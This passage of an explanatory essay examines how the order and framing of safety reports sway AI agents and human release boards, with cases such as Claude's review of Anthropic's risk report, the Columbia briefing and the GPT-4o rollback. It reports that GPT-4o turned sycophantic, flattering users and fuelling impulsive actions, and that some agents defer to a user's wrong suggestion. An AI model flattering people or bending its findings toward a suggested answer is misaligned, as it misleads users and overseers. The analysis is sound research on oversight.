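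Putting the wrong name first made the agents more likely to choose it. Among the nine models with a clear effect, the increase ranged from 8 to 66 percentage points. It was 26 points for Opus 5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Xiao and Yu gave the models the full text of all the relevant documents at once, they detected an effect of order in only one of the ten.

This suggests that an AI system will read a safety report more reliably if it receives the whole file than if it has to search for the parts. The difference may matter for OpenAI's separate test pages, because an agent that opens the most reassuring page first might answer before finding the others.

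However, Xiao and Yu caution that they did not run a matched test of order. Models that received everything at once didn't have to spend their three actions finding it, and most of the documents were under 20 words. An effect of order could reappear if models received a 200-page system card all at once.

Not opening the right document explains some models' mistakes better than others'. When the wrong person's name came first, Opus 5 never chose that person in the 58 trials where it opened the right person's document, but it chose wrongly in 43% of the trials where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the right document and still chose wrongly in 69% of those trials. Making an agent read more would probably help Opus 5 but do little for GPT-5.6 Sol.

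In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, mainly because its searches returned less evidence against the suggestion. Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. A director who asks "The company rates this risk as low, can you check?" may therefore get less evidence against that rating from one model than from another. Asking "What is the evidence on this risk?" would at least avoid suggesting the answer.

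### Do warnings and instructions help?

Warnings worked fairly well against spin in the older models, but results from 2026 are mixed. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier scores. On a summarisation task, the warning did not reduce their effect, and asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop in its score from 0.43 to 0.63 points. On the marketing messages, the same warning stopped a wrong label from reducing accuracy on average.

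Xiao and Yu got similarly uneven results when they told agents to search for evidence against their leading answer. When the user had made a wrong suggestion, this instruction raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for the model Qwen3-Next and by 30 for GLM-5. But MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate, even though it opened more of the opposing evidence.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested whether averaging several estimates, which can help people, also reduces bias in language models. Models gave five weighted estimates instead of a single answer. The tests covered a range of biases and included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang had registered 45 predictions in advance and confirmed the direction of 11. Only one of those effects was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful,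 and it was an increase in error.

In a later experiment, asking for weights widened the gap between a model's answers to differently framed versions of the same question by nearly four percentage points. One likely reason is that the five estimates come from a single answer and depend on each other, so they can share the same mistake. By contrast, a person who makes a second estimate weeks later has had time to forget the first.

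So far, changing what an AI reader sees looks safer than telling it to ignore part of what it sees. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt. A board reviewing a system card could give the model the test results and get its assessment before adding the developer's rating. The board should test this on the model it plans to use, since an instruction that helps one model can harm another.

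### Claude's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic has already used an AI reader to check one of its own reports. Its August Risk Report includes Claude Mythos 5's review of the misalignment assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave the model access to internal documents, code and Slack messages for the review, which took 24 minutes. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew.

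Claude began by disclosing its conflict of interest, as "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It judged the assessment candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, which the assessment relied on, had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
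- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude thought the company could have published a less specific version.

The review also revealed that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". A reader who saw only the new rating would not have known about this disagreement.

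Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. It published the assessment anyway, with the review attached. METR's review of the February report's section on automated research led to more revision. METR published one review of the text it received and another that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make. Publishing a criticism is better than hiding it, but people who read only the assessment still get the more reassuring version.

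The criticisms are the most valuable part of Claude's review because they go against Anthropic's interests, the company accepts them, and they depend on records that outsiders normally can't see. The outside reviewers of the same misalignment section had to rely on Anthropic's internal report. Claude could, at least in principle, compare the assessment with the underlying messages and code, and it found a specific omission that human reviewers can now ask about.

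Its favourable verdict is much weaker evidence. Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its question and controlled what it could search. Claude also had the company's draft to check against the records, so it may have focused on the draft's claims and missed problems the draft never mentioned. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, Claude models mostly resisted a user's wrong suggestion, but the documents were a few words long and had nothing to do with Claude. A single review also can't show whether another, with a different prompt or starting document, would have reached the same conclusion.

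The report also describes how Anthropic used another model to examine more evidence than any team could have read. After discovering the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters for contractors, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search contractors' messages in about 133 million exchanges for harmful content. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Employees read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Those checks could reveal false alarms but not dangerous conversations that Sonnet 5 had failed to flag.

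Anthropic could measure how much an AI reviewer misses by planting errors in a draft. Suppose staff removed ten known incidents and softened ten findings, then ran the review several times with the files in different orders. If Claude found 18 of the 20 changes each time, it would be somewhat reassuring that it flagged nothing in other parts of the report. If it found only five, or a different five each time, the company should use the review only to identify possible problems to investigate.

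## Have order and framing changed real deployment decisions?

No well-documented decision to release or restrict an AI model clearly depended on the order or wording of a safety report. Presentation may have contributed to some of these decisions, but the decision-makers also had weak evidence, deadlines or a reason to prefer one answer, and nobody gave a second group the same evidence in a different form for comparison. The most detailed record of a report influencing a dangerous decision comes from spaceflight, because investigators obtained slides, emails and meeting transcripts of the kind that AI developers normally keep private.

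### The Columbia briefing

In January 2003, about 80 seconds after the launch of the space shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's managers chose not to find out how bad the damage was while the shuttle was in orbit. As Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. This chronology comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

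Engineers analysed the strike with Crater, a program that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's protective tiles. Crater predicted that the debris had gone all the way through the tiles. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for the tiles' stronger lower layer. But nobody had validated the program for debris of this size.

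On 24 January the engineers used slides from Boeing to present their analysis to Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support. One slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which sounds as if the tiles were safer than the analysis suggested. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed a critique by Edward Tufte, an expert on information design, who pointed out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not to the predicted damage.

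The most important caveat was in the last line, which gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The engineers were therefore relying on data from pieces 640 times smaller (400 times, by a later estimate). Tufte proposed stating in the title that the models were irrelevant. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect in a test to enough damage to kill everyone on board. The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life.

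The last line of a slide can have the least influence, because the large title and levels of indentation make other lines look more important. This caveat, which came last, may therefore not have received the extra weight that auditors and doctors in the experiments usually gave to what they read last.

The managers who could order an inspection received much less than the slides:

| Time on 24 January | Audience | What they received about the foam |
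|---|---|---|
| 7 am | McCormack and a room crowded with engineers | A 40-minute briefing with slides on five damage scenarios |
| 8 am | The Mission Management Team, which made the decisions | A spoken summary of about three minutes, without the slides |
| Later | Anyone who relied on the official minutes | Nothing |

Early in the 8 am meeting, a flight official mentioned having told the crew that there were "no concerns" about the strike. About 25 minutes later, McCormack summarised the analysis by "jumping to the conclusion", which was that the tiles might have significant damage but the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. McCormack added that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris's size and where it had hit. Linda Ham, who chaired the team, restated this as no safety problem, only a possible repair after landing. The board noted that nobody asked a technical question.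 The team therefore heard the conclusion first and very little of the evidence afterwards.

### Why the slide was probably not decisive

The timing is the best reason to doubt that the slide determined what managers did. The engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing from the ground or from a satellite, and NASA staff had started to arrange this. Ham halted the effort on 22 January, two days before the slide briefing. The slide therefore can't have caused that decision, though a clearer one might have persuaded managers to reverse it.

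Managers had also heard a reassuring verdict before the team finished its analysis. On 21 January, a tile specialist they trusted wrote that the strike "should not be a problem". The board found that no manager questioned this view, although the specialist was not an expert on the reinforced carbon panels along the wing's front edge, which the foam might also have hit. This is the closest the Columbia record comes to the early-verdict effect that critics of conclusion-first reports fear. But the managers already believed that foam was harmless, so the specialist may only have confirmed what they thought.

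Ham could also recognise a weak argument. In an email on 21 January, Ham called NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after an earlier foam strike "lousy". But at that day's meeting, Ham dismissed the strike as an issue for the current mission, reasoning that "there is not much we can do about it". If Ham believed this, there was little reason to want a better report.

Even an excellent slide would have presented a mistaken analysis. The engineers themselves had concluded that their work did not show a danger to the flight, though they stressed the uncertainty. The slide also dealt with the tiles, but the fatal hole was in one of the carbon panels, which the briefing barely covered.

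More careful wording had already made little difference. At the readiness review before the previous shuttle flight, officials objected to charts stating that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue. They insisted on calling it an "accepted risk", because the danger was not zero. The flight went ahead, and by January managers were again treating foam strikes as no danger to the shuttle.

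The lack of an explicit request for photographs may have mattered more than how the engineers worded the slide. On 23 January they discussed adding a slide to explain why they still wanted photographs, but they dropped the idea after learning that managers had refused. Ham later said, according to Spaceflight Now, that she had accepted the results of the analysis and never received a formal request for satellite images. The board found that Ham had tried to find out who wanted the images by asking several managers, but had never asked the team analysing the strike. An explicit request on the first slide would at least have made this misunderstanding less likely to last.

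The board also found selective reporting in separate work by Robert Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, who simulated landings with two flat tyres in case the foam had damaged the landing gear. He sent the favourable results to a wide group of engineers but shared the worst ones only with Langley managers and a few others. The managers in charge of the mission heard about neither set. This is clear evidence that favourable results can reach more people in an organisation than unfavourable ones, though the worst simulation would not have revealed the hole in the wing.

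The board placed most of the blame on NASA's organisation. A finding that foam was dangerous could have delayed the next launch and the construction of the space station. The Mission Management Team met five times in 16 days, although the rules required daily meetings. Managers would not seek photographs until engineers proved that the shuttle was unsafe, but the engineers needed the photographs to prove it. The board cited NASA's heavy use of slides in place of technical papers as an example of poor communication within this larger problem.

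William Drenttel made a similar objection in Design Observer's *Edward Tufte* (2003), arguing that PowerPoint was "probably not a major contributor" because many people had recognised the danger and NASA's culture had led managers to ignore them. Tufte's own claim was narrower. In the interview that Drenttel criticised, Tufte accepted that PowerPoint had not brought Columbia down, but said that it had broken the argument into "tiny fragments". His later *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* emphasised that both the accident board and a 2005 review group had judged technical reports superior to slides for engineering work. Those judgments are a good reason to give a release board a written report, but they don't show that a written report would have led NASA's managers to order photographs.

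### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the decision to release it.

The people who approved the update had good scores from automated tests and favourable results from an A/B test, in which a small number of ordinary users tried the new version. They also had feedback from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

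OpenAI considered withholding the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". Willison (2025) concluded that the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than the experts' judgment.

OpenAI doesn't describe the document or briefing that the decision-makers received, or say which evidence came first or how the testers expressed their doubts. The record therefore doesn't show whether the decision-makers gave the numbers more weight than those doubts because a percentage seems firmer than a feeling.

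The favourable trial results were also poor evidence about sycophancy, because people often enjoy flattery and a trial that asks whether users like a model will tend to reward it. OpenAI believed that the same problem had affected training, where a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Moving the testers' comments to the top of a report would not have fixed the trial, but a warning beside the result that the trial could not distinguish a helpful model from a flattering one might have made the comments harder to dismiss.

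Hindsight may also make the testers look more reliable than they were. OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers thought an update felt slightly wrong and it turned out to be fine. If they had similar doubts about most updates, overruling them was more reasonable than it now appears.

The withdrawal is easier to explain, because OpenAI had new evidence. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring usage and reading user feedback, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a user's message. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

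Before the update, the safety tests that could stop a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress. OpenAI then promised several changes:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, as possible reasons to block a launch. It could do so on the basis of testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good.
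- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other tests and trials.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and give feedback before launch.
- It would describe known limitations when it announced updates, including small ones.

The first promise does the most to reduce the influence of presentation, because an expert's objection can now stop a launch without outweighing a good score. But OpenAI did not say how many testers must object or how serious the objection must be, so the people approving a release still have to weigh a vague comment against a precise number.

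### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In two decisions from 2025, the rule for uncertain cases seems to have mattered much more than how the evidence was described. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which included stronger security and filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring these protections, but it could not rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models.

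OpenAI did something similar in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it chose to treat the model as having "High" capability and activated the safeguards for that level.

In both cases, uncertainty led the company to add safeguards. If either company had required proof of danger first, the same test results would have allowed a release without those safeguards, however the report was worded.

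OpenAI had more discretion than Anthropic, though. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to decide which safety level each model needed, and its staff asked whether each test's result could "rule out" or "rule in" a threshold. OpenAI described its decision as a precaution it had chosen to take, and a reassuring report could more easily change a voluntary decision.

Presentation could also have mattered one step earlier, when staff judged whether the evidence was uncertain or reassuring. The public documents can't settle this, because the companies published them with the releases and didn't include the internal drafts. They also can't show what either company would have done if precaution had been more expensive. Both could switch on safeguards and still launch their products. Executives facing a six-month delay might have looked much harder for a reading of the evidence that ruled out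 the danger.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners, who would use it to defend software against attack. In testing, the model had found and exploited, without human guidance, "zero-day" flaws (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic still published a system card, its first for a model it had not made generally available.

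Someone who read only the card's ratings of catastrophic risk would probably have expected an ordinary release:

| Risk | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, given the safeguards |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty, even if the company released the model to everyone |
| Misaligned models | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
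| Automated research | Threshold not crossed, though with less confidence than for any earlier model |

Anthropic restricted the release because of evidence about hacking, which fell outside the ratings that its Responsible Scaling Policy emphasises. The company stated in a footnote that the policy had not required it to limit the release. The headline conclusions therefore didn't determine the decision, and a reader of them could easily have misunderstood how worried the company was.

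The wording of Anthropic's footnote fits two interpretations, so readers can understand it differently. In *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter considered the pessimistic reading that the policy had failed to control a dangerous release. The commenter preferred the reading that the model posed a specific threat that called for a limited release, but not the kind of general danger that the policy covers.

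Anthropic has disclosed more than usual about the steps before this decision. It was so concerned about the model's likely abilities that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use the model widely. An early version passed, and staff got access on 24 February. The assessment of catastrophic risks went through much the same internal steps as a risk report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. Anthropic also planned for internal and external reviewers to comment on the redactions in a separate report on the model's alignment risk.

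But this describes who judged the risks that the policy covers. Anthropic doesn't identify who decided to restrict the model because of its hacking ability, or what those people saw first. They may have seen a table of scores, a written summary or a demonstration of a working attack. A demonstration could be far more persuasive than a score, even if both came from the same test, so an outsider trying to judge the effect of presentation would most need to know what those people saw.

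Anthropic's evidence is also becoming easier to frame in different ways. The model reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, so staff had to rely more on noisy trends and users' opinions of its strengths and weaknesses. A summary's writer has much more freedom in presenting a collection of opinions than a test score. Late in its evaluation, Anthropic also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

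Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company solved the problem by creating Fable as a separate option with additional safeguards. The product had changed, so the wording of a report isn't needed to explain the change in decision.

Anthropic's later rating change is a more direct test of wording, but still a weak one. The company raised its misalignment rating to "low" and released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 soon after, so the new word didn't prevent their release. The change may have led to stronger safeguards or closer scrutiny inside the company, and the rating was still below whatever level would have stopped the launch.

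### An experiment with 42 model cards

Unlike case histories, an experiment can show what would have happened with a different report. The best experiment on real AI documentation is part of *What's documented in AI?*, the study of model cards on Hugging Face. Fewer than half of the models on the platform had cards, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. That doesn't show that cards attract users, because developers may take more trouble to document models that are already popular.

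The researchers therefore chose 42 popular models that had no model card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged roughly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers uploaded them in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after each upload. For comparison, they also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they didn't change.

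| | Models given cards | Change in downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

Downloads of the comparison models rose by 2.4% in the first period, so the first batch of cards had no visible effect. In the second period, downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly, so the 29% increase looks like a real effect of the cards. The average increase across all 42 models was about 12%, but the two results differ too much for this average to be a reliable estimate of what another batch would do.

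The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, since the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving, which fell on 24 November. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular could account for much of the increase.

The experiment also compared a detailed card with little or no card. This gave users more information as well as a better presentation, so it did not test order or framing alone. A long card may also have made a model look more professional to people who never read it. Downloading a free model takes one click, whereas a release board has to weigh a possible catastrophe against months of work and substantial revenue.

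No published experiment appears to have tested how a real AI release board or AI regulator responds to the same safety evidence in different orders or wordings. The closest professional substitutes are the auditors, doctors and judges in the earlier experiments, most of whom assessed hypothetical cases. Most of what is known about real boards comes from companies' own accounts of their past decisions.
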